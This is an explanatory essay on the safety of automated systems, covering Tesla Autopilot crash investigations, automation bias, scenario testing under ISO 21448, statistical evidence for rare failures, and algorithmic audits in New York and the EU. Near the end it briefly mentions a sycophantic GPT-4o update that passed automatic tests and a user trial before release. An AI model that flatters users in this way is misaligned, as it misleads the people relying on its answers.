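People are poor at passively watching a system for long periods, as Hoffmann notes of partly automated cars, whose drivers no longer steer but must be ready to take over at any moment. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, uses the term *automation complacency* for the combination of trusting a system too much and tending to stop monitoring it. A complacent driver doesn't see a stopped lorry, for example. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output as more objective and truthful than it is. A reviewer with this bias examines the evidence but gives the machine's verdict too much weight.

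Complacency can cancel out an improvement in the system. The following figures are invented:

| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that need correction, per million km | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share of errors the driver misses | 0.1% | 20% |
| Uncorrected errors per million km | 10 | 20 |

The newer system makes a hundredth as many errors as the older one, but twice as many go uncorrected. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year has to correct the older system about three times a week and the newer one about once every eight months. The newer system would be safer than the older one if the driver missed fewer than 10 per cent of its errors, or if it made only one error per million kilometres, even if the driver missed every one. The dangerous stage is in between, when a system is reliable enough that people stop watching it but still needs supervision.

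Overreliance is hard to fix through training or design. Hoffmann reports that explaining a system's output, which many people expect to reduce overreliance, has made cognitive biases worse in some cases. People who know little about AI rely on its recommendations more, but people who know more sometimes distrust it so much that their decisions become less accurate.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to supervise the system constantly. NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, after Teslas using Autopilot repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked at the scenes of earlier accidents.

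NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) examines 16 crashes into emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the crashes with video, the scene ahead would have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Nine of these drivers received no alert about their attention before the final minute, and four of those nine received none at all during that use of Autopilot.

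Most of these drivers had apparently done what the car's monitoring required. Tesla used hands on the wheel as a proxy for attention, but a driver can hold the wheel without watching the road. In ISO's terms, this looks like an insufficiency of specification, because even a perfect sensor for hands would not have detected that a driver was looking away.

NHTSA went on to review 956 reported crashes. It set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or the data were insufficient. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups. The last column of the table is an inference from ISO's definitions:

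| What happened | Crashes | Closest idea in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| The car hit something that an attentive driver had time to react to | 211 | Indirect misuse |
| The car left a slippery road, in conditions outside Tesla's recommendations | 145 | Direct misuse |
| The driver switched off Autosteer by accident and the car left the road | 111 | Mode confusion |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. The driver could have seen it for at least five seconds before impact in 59 of these, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten seconds. Across 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82 per cent of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

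In the accidental switch-offs, firm pressure on the steering wheel turned off Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. Of the 55 crashes of this kind that NHTSA studied most closely, 43 happened within five seconds of the switch-off.

NHTSA also tested other carmakers' systems, which let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves. Autopilot instead resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. NHTSA criticised the name "Autopilot", since other carmakers use words such as "assist". It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and took over much of the driving.

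These figures can't show whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it. NHTSA looked at crashes, so it saw when supervision had failed but not when a driver stepped in. The crash count is also incomplete, because Tesla mostly received data about crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that US police record. But the evidence does support the narrower conclusion that drivers could satisfy Tesla's monitoring without watching the road.

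On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all 2,031,220 US cars with Autopilot. It conceded in its filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that enlarged warnings on some models and tightened monitoring in some situations, such as just after the driver switches Autopilot on. Drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings lose Autopilot for a week. Owners can also choose a setting that ends cruise control if they accidentally switch Autopilot off, so the car slows noticeably.

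NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 after finding a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It opened a recall query the same day. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that part of the remedy was optional and easy to reverse. NHTSA asked Tesla how far the updated cars had driven on Autopilot, since a crash count alone can't show whether the update worked.

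NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes a test with the cabin camera obscured, in which the agency's engineers found no difference between updated and older software in when the warnings began. The update may therefore have changed little about how soon the car reacts to inattention when the camera can't see the driver.

By January 2026, 98.8 per cent of the recalled cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't measure whether their drivers pay more attention. The recall query still seems to be open. CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software* listed Autopilot among the systems already under investigation when NHTSA began a later inquiry into Teslas that ran red lights.

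### Reviewers who agreed with the software

A driver may have only seconds to notice an error. Staff who checked English tests for the testing company ETS could listen to a recording, but still let false accusations through.

The voice recognition software, which looked for people who had sent someone else to take the test, flagged 97 per cent of the recordings over three years. Two staff members had to agree before ETS declared a flagged result invalid. Staff agreed that more than half of the flagged recordings were invalid and called the rest "questionable".

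A flag that appears on nearly every recording contains almost no information. By Bayes' rule, the probability that someone cheated, given a flag, is

$$P(\text{cheated}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{cheated})\,P(\text{cheated})}{P(\text{flag})}\le\frac{P(\text{cheated})}{0.97}$$

because $P(\text{flag}\mid\text{cheated})$ can't be more than 1. If 10 per cent of the candidates had cheated, a flag could raise the probability for any one of them to 10.3 per cent at most. The reviewers should have treated a flagged recording almost exactly like one they had picked at random.

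Hoffmann suggests that automation bias influenced the reviewers, along with *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. This is an inference from the outcome. It isn't known whether the reviewers had any training in comparing voices, and untrained people might have made many mistakes even if software hadn't flagged the recordings. But anchoring would explain why the two-reviewer rule gave so little protection, because two people who both know that the software has flagged a recording can make the same mistake for the same reason.

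The problem should have been clear from the totals, though not from any single recording. If the reviewers were right, about half of all candidates, or more, had sent somebody else to take the test. ETS could also have tested the reviewers by mixing in recordings from people whose identity it had confirmed, hiding the flags, and counting how many of the confirmed recordings the reviewers called invalid.

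### Doctors who had reasons not to overrule a score

In the US, a tool called NarxCare uses a national database of prescriptions to give doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids or overdosing. The company that supplies it emphasises that the score should inform decisions about care, not automate them.

Hoffmann explains why doctors find it hard to use the score that way. Many states require them to consult the program before they prescribe controlled drugs. In some states, police can see the data without a warrant and use it to prosecute doctors and patients. A doctor who prescribes despite a high score, and turns out to be wrong, may lose their licence. If the doctor refuses and the score was wrong, the patient stays in pain, but the doctor is unlikely to be punished.

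A doctor can therefore recognise that a score is wrong and still follow it. Training doctors to question computers wouldn't help much, because this isn't automation bias. According to Hoffmann, doctors have relied heavily on the scores and prescribed less overall, even to people with a legitimate need. Patients with chronic pain or several serious illnesses have had trouble getting their medicine. It is hard to tell how much of this the scores caused, because fear of prosecution would make doctors cautious even without them. The remedy is probably mostly outside the software, such as protecting doctors who record a good reason for overruling a score.

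### When the user is supposed to do the thinking

A student who gets a correct answer from tutoring software may still learn nothing, because the student was supposed to do the thinking. Hoffmann mentions homework done with AI as misuse without malice, because students may unintentionally damage their own learning.

Suppose two students use the same AI maths tutor for the same exercises. One tries each problem first and asks for help with the step where she got stuck. The other pastes in the problem and copies out the solution. The tutor's answers are correct in both cases, but only the first student has practised, and the second may not notice the lack of practice until the exam.

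A developer can't assume that an AI tutor helps students just because its explanations are good. The tutor could ask students to attempt a problem before it shows the solution, but a student in a hurry might type anything to get past that step.

### Are careless users to blame?

Tesla has argued in court that the user was to blame for a crash. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 100 kilometres an hour and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo.

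Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers", Carscoops reported. When it challenged the verdict, the company warned that the judgment would discourage innovation and harm road safety (Fortune, 2025). This argument has some merit, because a carmaker that has to pay whenever somebody ignores clear instructions may hold back a feature that would prevent more crashes than it causes.

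In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). Tesla was ordered to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in July, when a coalition of business groups asked the court to throw the verdict out (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). They argue that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry.

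A careless driver and a poor design can both contribute to the same crash, so blaming one doesn't clear the other. NHTSA wrote in 2022 that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the system's design or operation makes the misuse foreseeable. A driver who looks for a phone at 100 kilometres an hour is reckless, but once investigators have found 211 crashes in which an attentive driver would have had time to react, the carmaker can expect more of them. Nobody can make two million drivers permanently attentive, but Tesla can change the monitoring in their cars with an update.

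Developers also influence how much people trust a system. Raji and colleagues criticise guidelines that call for the public to trust AI rather than for institutions to make it reliable enough to deserve trust. A company that advertises its system as nearly self-driving encourages the overconfidence that ISO lists as a cause of misuse, which weakens the company's case for blaming drivers.

The objection is strongest for deliberate abuse, such as a driver hanging a weight on the steering wheel to fool the sensor. ISO 21448 would probably exclude this as feature abuse. The objection is weakest when the person harmed wasn't using the system. Benavides Leon was standing beside a parked car, the English-test candidates had no say in how ETS checked their recordings, and the patients in pain never chose to have a score.

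## Testing for conditions nobody has listed

After investigators had counted hundreds of Autopilot crashes, Tesla had good reason to expect that drivers would look away from the road. Developers have no such record before a release, so they have to search for harmful conditions that perhaps nobody has thought of, and then estimate how many they have missed.

### The four scenario areas

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. A *scenario* is a sequence of scenes, such as a car rounding a bend while a sign comes into view against low sun. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the four areas as in this table, which uses invented examples for an emergency brake:

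| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car brakes correctly for a stopped van in daylight | Area 2: the car brakes for a certain sign in low sun, and the developers know it |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: nobody has tested a horse trailer, but the car would handle it well | Area 3: nobody has tested a mirrored lorry, and the car would not brake for it |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. They shrink area 2 by changing the brake so that it no longer reacts to the sign. When testers discover the problem with the mirrored lorry, that scenario moves from area 3 to area 2, and the developers can start to fix it.

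*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. One scenario that occurs once in a thousand trips can matter more than a hundred that each occur once in a billion trips. The standard therefore asks developers to evaluate the risk of known scenarios explicitly and to use statistical testing to argue that the risk from unknown ones is low enough.

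Known scenarios can also vary by organization, because each manufacturer or testing body may have its own database of them (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023, *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*). Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car, so a software update can make a known, harmless scenario hazardous without anyone noticing.

### Ways to find triggering conditions

The simplest method needs only a few engineers and a list of *guide words*. They take an intended behaviour, such as braking for a stationary vehicle, and ask what would happen with "no", "less" or "more" of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply this method to automated speed control. If the car brakes too little or not at all, it can hit the vehicle in front, and if it brakes more than necessary, the vehicle behind may hit it.

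Engineers can use guide words to list hazardous behaviours, but they still have to work out what could trigger each one, such as a road sign in low sun. The method is cheap and can begin before any software exists, but it depends heavily on the experience of the people using it.

*System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas, looks at how people and machines control one another. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, describe its four steps. The Waymo car that asked a remote employee about a school bus in Austin makes a good example:

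1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury to a child, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car moving past a bus while children cross.
2. They draw a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The car sends a question and pictures, the employee answers, and the company trains the employee.
3. They look for control actions that would be unsafe. Answering "No" is unsafe when the bus's signals are on, and even a correct answer may be unsafe if it comes too late.
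4. They ask how each unsafe action could come about. The picture might be too dark, or the software might accept an answer that contradicts its own cameras.

These causes are hypothetical, but an analyst could have listed them before the incident without assuming a faulty component. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2021), a draft of the current standard, has an annex on STPA. Patel and colleagues note that STPA requires expertise in modelling control structures and detailed information about how the system operates.

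Computers can search many more cases than people can. A tester starts with a scenario that has ranges instead of fixed values. In an example from Birkemeyer and colleagues, a car drives through a city at 20 to 60 km/h while a pedestrian crosses at 2 to 6 km/h. An *optimisation* program picks values, runs the simulation, scores how dangerous the result was, and adjusts the values to make the next run more dangerous. One program tries to leave the car as little room to drive in as possible. The search is good at finding a particular car's weaknesses, but it can keep refining one bad case and never find a different one.

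*Combinatorial testing* spreads the effort more evenly. With ten conditions, such as weather, road surface and type of vehicle ahead, and five values for each, there are $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, combinations. But there are only 1,125 pairs of values from different conditions, and each test covers 45 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair. If the brake misreads a sign only when low sun, a wet road and a bend coincide, those tests may still miss the problem.

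Customers' cars can record conditions that nobody thought to simulate. Reichenbächer and colleagues at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen are developing a way to condense each recorded drive into a series of actions, such as "changes lane" or "slows down", with curves that describe speed and position. Cars could then send these short descriptions wirelessly, and engineers could estimate how often each scenario occurs in real traffic. Storage, bandwidth and the protection of personal data limit what the cars can send.

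ISO 21448 requires developers to set up field monitoring before release. A car can record when it makes an emergency manoeuvre or when the driver unexpectedly takes over. But if the car fails to detect a pedestrian and passes safely by luck, neither event occurs, and the developer may never hear about it.

Birkemeyer and colleagues reviewed 159 articles on generating scenarios and found that none of the methods met the standard's needs. Most methods used recorded data, and few researchers used random generation. Even the automated methods that addressed every aspect of a scenario, from road layout to weather, left out things a car may well meet, such as gravel, yellow lane markings, motorbikes or a broken bulb in a traffic light. They recommend combining methods, because optimisation finds hazards, combinatorial methods cover more scenarios and recorded data keep the scenarios realistic.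 Random tests could also help to reveal unexpected conditions, and ISO 34502, the standard on test scenarios, includes an annex on using them to find unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022).

The review by Patel and colleagues covers 51 papers from 2018 to 2023. Researchers used STPA, for example, to write requirements for learned components, and Bayesian networks to calculate how uncertain conditions combine. Many methods needed data or computing power that a developer may not have, and researchers had tried some of them on only one driving function or only in simulation. Patel and colleagues also found too little work on how drivers behave, and no unified criteria for evaluating safety measures. Without these criteria, a developer has little basis for choosing one method over another and can't easily prove that a search was thorough.

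### How many clean trials are enough

A list of passed tests doesn't say how often the system will cause harm. To estimate that, testers need trials that resemble real use. Suppose a harmful event has the same probability $p$ on every trip, and the trips are independent. The probability of $n$ trips without the event is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5 per cent chance:

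$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10 million, a developer needs about 30 million trips without the event. If the event happens once during the test, the requirement rises to about 47 million trips.

Deaths are so rare that it takes an enormous amount of driving to show that a driverless fleet is safe. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) uses an estimate of one fatal accident per 250 million kilometres for human drivers. A driverless fleet would have to cover 750 million kilometres without a death to show that it was at least as safe. At the two million miles a week that Waymo was driving in July 2025, this would take about four and a half years. Showing that the fleet was ten times as safe would take 45 years.

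*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) estimates that verifying a target of one death per billion hours would take 30 billion miles of driving. Even that seems too low for 95 per cent confidence. At 30 miles an hour, 30 billion miles take a billion hours, and a fleet averaging one death per billion hours would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving that far without a death. Under the $3/n$ rule, the fleet would need to drive 90 billion miles without a death.

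Developers can reduce the distance if they have good evidence from other sources. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) combines road tests with the confidence that engineers already have from simulations and checks of subsystems. If they start out 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 100 million, 8.3 million clean trips would make them 95 per cent confident that it is below 1 in 10 million, even under the least favourable assumptions consistent with their initial belief. But the reduction depends on the initial 90 per cent, which a developer who wants to release a product has a reason to overestimate.

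Counting near misses also shortens the test because near misses are more common than crashes, but they are only a proxy for crash risk. A car could have fewer near misses in ordinary traffic and still crash more often in fog.

Many developers prefer to test selected dangerous scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, warn that the remaining risk is unknown even after a car has passed every scenario on a list. To calculate an overall failure rate, a tester also needs to know how often each type of scenario occurs:

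$$\theta=\sum_i \theta_i\,w_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the failure rate within scenario type $i$, and $w_i$ is that type's share of real driving. A car may fail half its tests with overturned lorries and still be fairly safe overall, because overturned lorries are rare.

Selected scenarios aren't always better for finding problems, either. Suppose one tester divides 1,000 tests equally among 100 types of scenario, and another samples 1,000 scenarios at random from real traffic. If the car's only weakness is in a type that makes up 1 in 10,000 scenarios, the first tester tries that type ten times and the second will probably never see it. If that type makes up a fifth of scenarios instead, the first tester still tries it only ten times, while the second tries it about 200 times.

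It also matters which problems developers fix. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A team could fix hundreds of these faults and barely improve safety.

Simulated trials are cheap to run, but they are useful evidence only if the car fails about as often in the simulator as it would on the road. Zhao and colleagues illustrate a way to check this with made-up figures. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios (3.4 per cent) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 per cent). The testers want to be 95 per cent confident that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the data support only 83 per cent confidence, so the simulator fails the check. Even a simulator that passes might produce the right number of near misses for the wrong reasons.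 For very rare harms, the real sample will usually contain no failures, which leaves almost nothing to compare with the simulated results.

### Why old evidence loses value

The $3/n$ rule assumes that the failure rate stays constant. Zhao and colleagues note that software updates and changes in the surroundings can break this assumption. Strictly speaking, the 30 million clean trips don't count as evidence for an updated version unless the developer can show that the update doesn't affect the hazardous behaviour. This is hard to show when parts depend on one another, as Waymo's planning and prediction software did in the school-bus cases.

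Developers should rerun the old scenarios on the new version to check whether the update has made any of them hazardous. Rerunning them can't reveal new problems in scenarios that aren't in the database.

Evidence can also lose value when the software stays the same. Suppose a taxi service has completed 30 million clean trips, 1 per cent of them in heavy rain. The upper bound on the overall rate is 1 in 10 million, but only 300,000 trips were in heavy rain, so the bound for those conditions is 1 in 100,000. If the service expands to a city where half of all trips are in heavy rain, the same data can only rule out an overall rate above 1 in 200,000, which is a bound fifty times weaker.

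### Estimating how much is missing

The Good–Turing estimate, which predicts how often a language model will meet a fact it has never seen, also works for driving scenarios. Suppose a fleet has made 100,000 trips, engineers have sorted them by kind, and 40 kinds have occurred exactly once. The chance that the next trip is of a new kind is about

$$\frac{40}{100{,}000}=0.04\%$$

This is 1 trip in 2,500, or 4,000 trips a year for a fleet that makes 10 million. The estimate covers areas 3 and 4 together, and most new kinds of trip will probably be harmless. If 1 in 100 of the new trips led to hazardous behaviour, the rate would be 1 in 250,000 trips, still far above 1 in 10 million.

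The result depends on what the engineers count as a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, tested this with 1,533 short recordings from motion sensors worn by two people. Sorting the recordings by activity alone, such as walking, gave 14 kinds. Sorting by the tilt of the chest sensor as well gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With each addition, a larger share of the same recordings fell into kinds with too few examples.

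Pal and colleagues also sorted 275 hospital admissions by diagnosis. About 95 per cent were in categories with fewer than five admissions, and a finely divided set of motion recordings gave the same percentage. They take the match as evidence of a general pattern in machine learning. I think the match reflects how finely they divided the data more than a general pattern, because 275 patients spread over a long list of diagnoses will nearly always leave most categories almost empty. Their calculation also treats each category's share of the sample as its true probability, so it assigns zero probability to categories that never appeared, which are the ones a developer most wants to know about.

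A sensible definition would separate trips only by differences that might change what the system does, such as the angle of the sun for a camera, and would ignore details like the driver's name. Developers can't always know which differences matter, so it helps to repeat the estimate with finer and coarser categories. Future trips must also resemble past ones, or a low estimate from one city will be misleading in another.

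Some systems may have too many rare problems for testing to find. A car with one problem that occurs on 1 in 10,000 trips has the same total rate of problems as a car with a thousand problems that each occur on 1 in 10 million. But fixing the first problem found removes all of the risk in the first car and only a thousandth of it in the second. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that when there are many rare triggering events, finding enough of them to be highly confident may cost more than any developer can afford.

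### When there is no operating domain

Someone testing a motorway driving assistant can start with motorways, though even this domain is hard to define. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* and know of no method that defines an operating domain completely. A general-purpose assistant has no such domain. People ask it about medicines, contracts and their marriages, sometimes in the same conversation.

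Testing the assistant on thirty million prompts written by testers measures how often it fails on those prompts, which may differ greatly from what customers ask. A sample of real conversations would be better, but it raises privacy problems, and people's habits change as they discover new uses. Failures are also harder to recognise than a crash, because somebody has to check whether, for example, advice about a drug was wrong. If the checkers miss half of the harmful answers, the upper bound on the rate of such answers doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

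Testers therefore combine several methods. They use benchmarks, the better of which vary the wording of each question. In *red teaming*, people try to get harmful answers from the assistant. Companies also release a new version to a small group of users and watch what happens. These methods can reveal a weakness, but a clean result doesn't show that harm is rare. OpenAI's automatic tests and user trial looked good before it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

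The older engineering methods still help. An engineer could apply guide words to the pharmacy assistant and ask what happens if it gives no warning, expresses more certainty than the evidence supports, or mentions fewer side effects than the customer needs to know about. Rismani and colleagues tried STPA on a linear model that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a system that learns to set insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They found that the main steps carried over, with adjustments for opaque systems and complex outputs. STPA also keeps Leveson's broad idea of loss, so it can include harms other than injuries. Case studies like these show that the method is workable, but not how many hazards it misses.

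A company can also give an assistant a narrower job. If the pharmacy limits its assistant to interactions between 2,000 medicines, there are about two million pairs, and software could compare the assistant's answer for each pair with a database. Customers would still misspell names, use foreign brand names and describe medicines vaguely, but the pharmacy would have a list to start from. It could apply the Good–Turing estimate to its own records by counting the drug names that only one customer had typed.

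### What to do about a known limit

When testing turns up a limit and the risk exceeds the acceptance criterion, the developers have to change something. ISO groups the measures under modifying the system, restricting its functions, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. For the brake that reacts to signs in low sun, the main options are:

| Measure | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
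| Improve the function | Train the software on more signs, or add a sensor | Time and money, and the new version needs new evidence |
| Restrict it | Switch the brake off on roads with known problem signs | Drivers on those roads lose the protection |
| Detect the limit and abstain | Don't brake when glare makes the image unreliable | The brake misses some real collisions |
| Hand over control | Alert the driver, who decides whether to brake | The driver needs time and has to be attentive |
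| Warn | Tell drivers that low sun can cause false braking | Many will forget it or never read it |
| Withdraw | Disable the brake in every car | Everybody loses the protection |

Restricting a function works only if the system or its user can tell where the restriction applies. If a car can't reliably distinguish a motorway from the road beside it, a motorway-only restriction won't be reliable either.

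Developers can measure the drawbacks of abstaining. In the test by Kalai and colleagues, the share of questions Gemini 3 Pro declined rose from about 1 per cent to about 30 per cent when it abstained if its two answers disagreed. It avoided nearly two wrong answers for every correct one it gave up. That is worthwhile for advice about medicines but perhaps not for pub quiz questions, and generating the second answer adds to computing costs.

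An emergency braking system can leave a decision to the driver, who is still in charge, but a driverless taxi has to bring itself to what ISO calls a *minimal risk condition*, such as standing at the side of the road. Stopping in a traffic lane instead may create a new hazard.

If a driver needs ten seconds to put down a book, understand the situation and take control, a car at 100 km/h will travel about 280 metres in that time. The car therefore has to detect that it is reaching its limit at least 280 metres before the danger. Warnings are easier to engineer, but people learn to ignore them if too many are false.

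Withdrawing a system can increase harm. If an automatic brake prevents 50 injuries a year and causes one, disabling it adds 49 injuries a year until the developers have a repair. But the person injured by false braking may be the driver behind, who never bought the system and gets little benefit from it. A developer who keeps the system enabled therefore has to justify the risk to that driver as well as the total number of injuries.

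## What an audit of the intended function would examine

An *audit* checks a developer's justification for a system's risks by gathering evidence and comparing it with stated criteria. If the criteria come from the system's specification, an auditor can approve a system whose specification is flawed. For example, a car's camera that meets its accepted error rate will pass, even if errors at that rate make cars stop on motorways.

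### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that screen candidates with some kinds of hiring software to hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the *impact ratio* for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination.

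Employers buy these tools to find suitable people, but the auditor doesn't have to check whether the tools do so. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an auditor may examine other features, but that the rules require only a comparison of groups. Consumer Reports' *New Research* mentions a reporter who answered an interview app's questions entirely in German and scored 6 out of 9 for English. An app that gave everyone random scores would do very well in a bias audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1 in a large sample.

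Some published audits came close to this. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports covering 116 audits, and 16 per cent of the reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. Some of the test data was scores from a random number generator.

The required measure can also miss discrimination. For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, but employers choose their own cut-off. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is then 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, the ratio is 0.25.

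Missing data add more uncertainty. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ known members of a group, and another $x$ applicants of unknown background all belonged to that group, its true selection rate would be somewhere in the range

$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

If 40 of 100 women are selected and the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from 20 to 70 per cent. These limits assume that all the unknown applicants were women and that either none or all of them were selected. Compared with a rate of 50 per cent for men, the impact ratio could be between 0.4 and 1.4. Under this extreme assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had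 the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

The law sets no minimum ratio and lets employers keep using a tool with a low one. More than half of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked at 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. They couldn't tell how many of the rest were breaking the law, because an employer without a report may not use such a tool or may consider its tool exempt.

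Official checks missed problems too. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city department in charge reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the state comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

Auditors know that the required audit is narrow. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out these audits, argues that mathematical measures alone can't capture the effects of bias. But the auditor's client is the employer, and one of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024) cared about candidates but didn't think it was an auditor's job to meet both their needs and the company's.

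### Online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much broader task. The largest platforms must assess the *systemic risks* of their services every year, including risks to health, elections and children, and pay an independent auditor to check whether they comply with the Act. Nineteen companies published the first reports at the end of 2024.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that auditors often took their criteria from the companies they audited. For Facebook, the accounting firm EY copied its criteria from the text of the law and added management's definitions where there were any. EY's contract with Meta ruled out opinions on how to interpret the law. At YouTube, EY checked that the main parameters in the recommender's code matched those the company had published. This check is useful, but YouTube could pass it by accurately describing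 a harmful ranking formula. EY also stated that it gave no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) compares the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The Act bans advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor. Meta's auditors judged this by the age the user had stated. A fourteen-year-old who claims to be twenty therefore counts as an adult, and Meta's software can show her targeted advertisements and still meet the criterion. Children lying about their age is one of the easiest kinds of misuse to foresee.

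Auditors also had little reason to admit uncertainty. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, wrote that it couldn't establish whether users' controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. YouTube's auditor published no accuracy figures for the software that tells minors from adults, but wrote that it had validated the software and gave YouTube a positive conclusion.

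Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes that nearly all the first-year audit reports included negative conclusions. EY and KPMG skipped subjects that the European Commission was investigating, but X's auditor, FTI Consulting, criticised the company's risk assessments while they were under investigation. But auditors can find many breaches without examining the main function. Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* concludes that the first assessments and audits largely neglected how a platform's design contributes to risk. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that, after three rounds, the assessments are still unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

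### Before anyone builds the system

Developers have spent most of the money by the time an auditor examines a finished product. Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *AI Mismatches*, propose an earlier check, in which a team compares the performance a task needs with the performance the team can realistically achieve. Moderately good speech recognition is enough for voicemail, because people can guess a garbled word from the context, but not for a court transcript, where the exact wording matters.

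The method grew out of 774 cases. Of these, 261 involved harm, and the rest were common AI products and examples from industry. Saxena and colleagues left out deliberate misuse and concentrated on systems that people had used as intended. They arranged the causes of trouble in seven grids, each with three levels on both axes. The three main grids compare:

- expected performance with the minimum the task requires
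- expected differences in performance between groups of people with the importance of avoiding them
- expected performance with the severity of errors

The other four help a team fill in the main ones. They cover the quality of the data, important facts missing from it, how many errors users expect and can tolerate, and how easily people can detect and correct an error.

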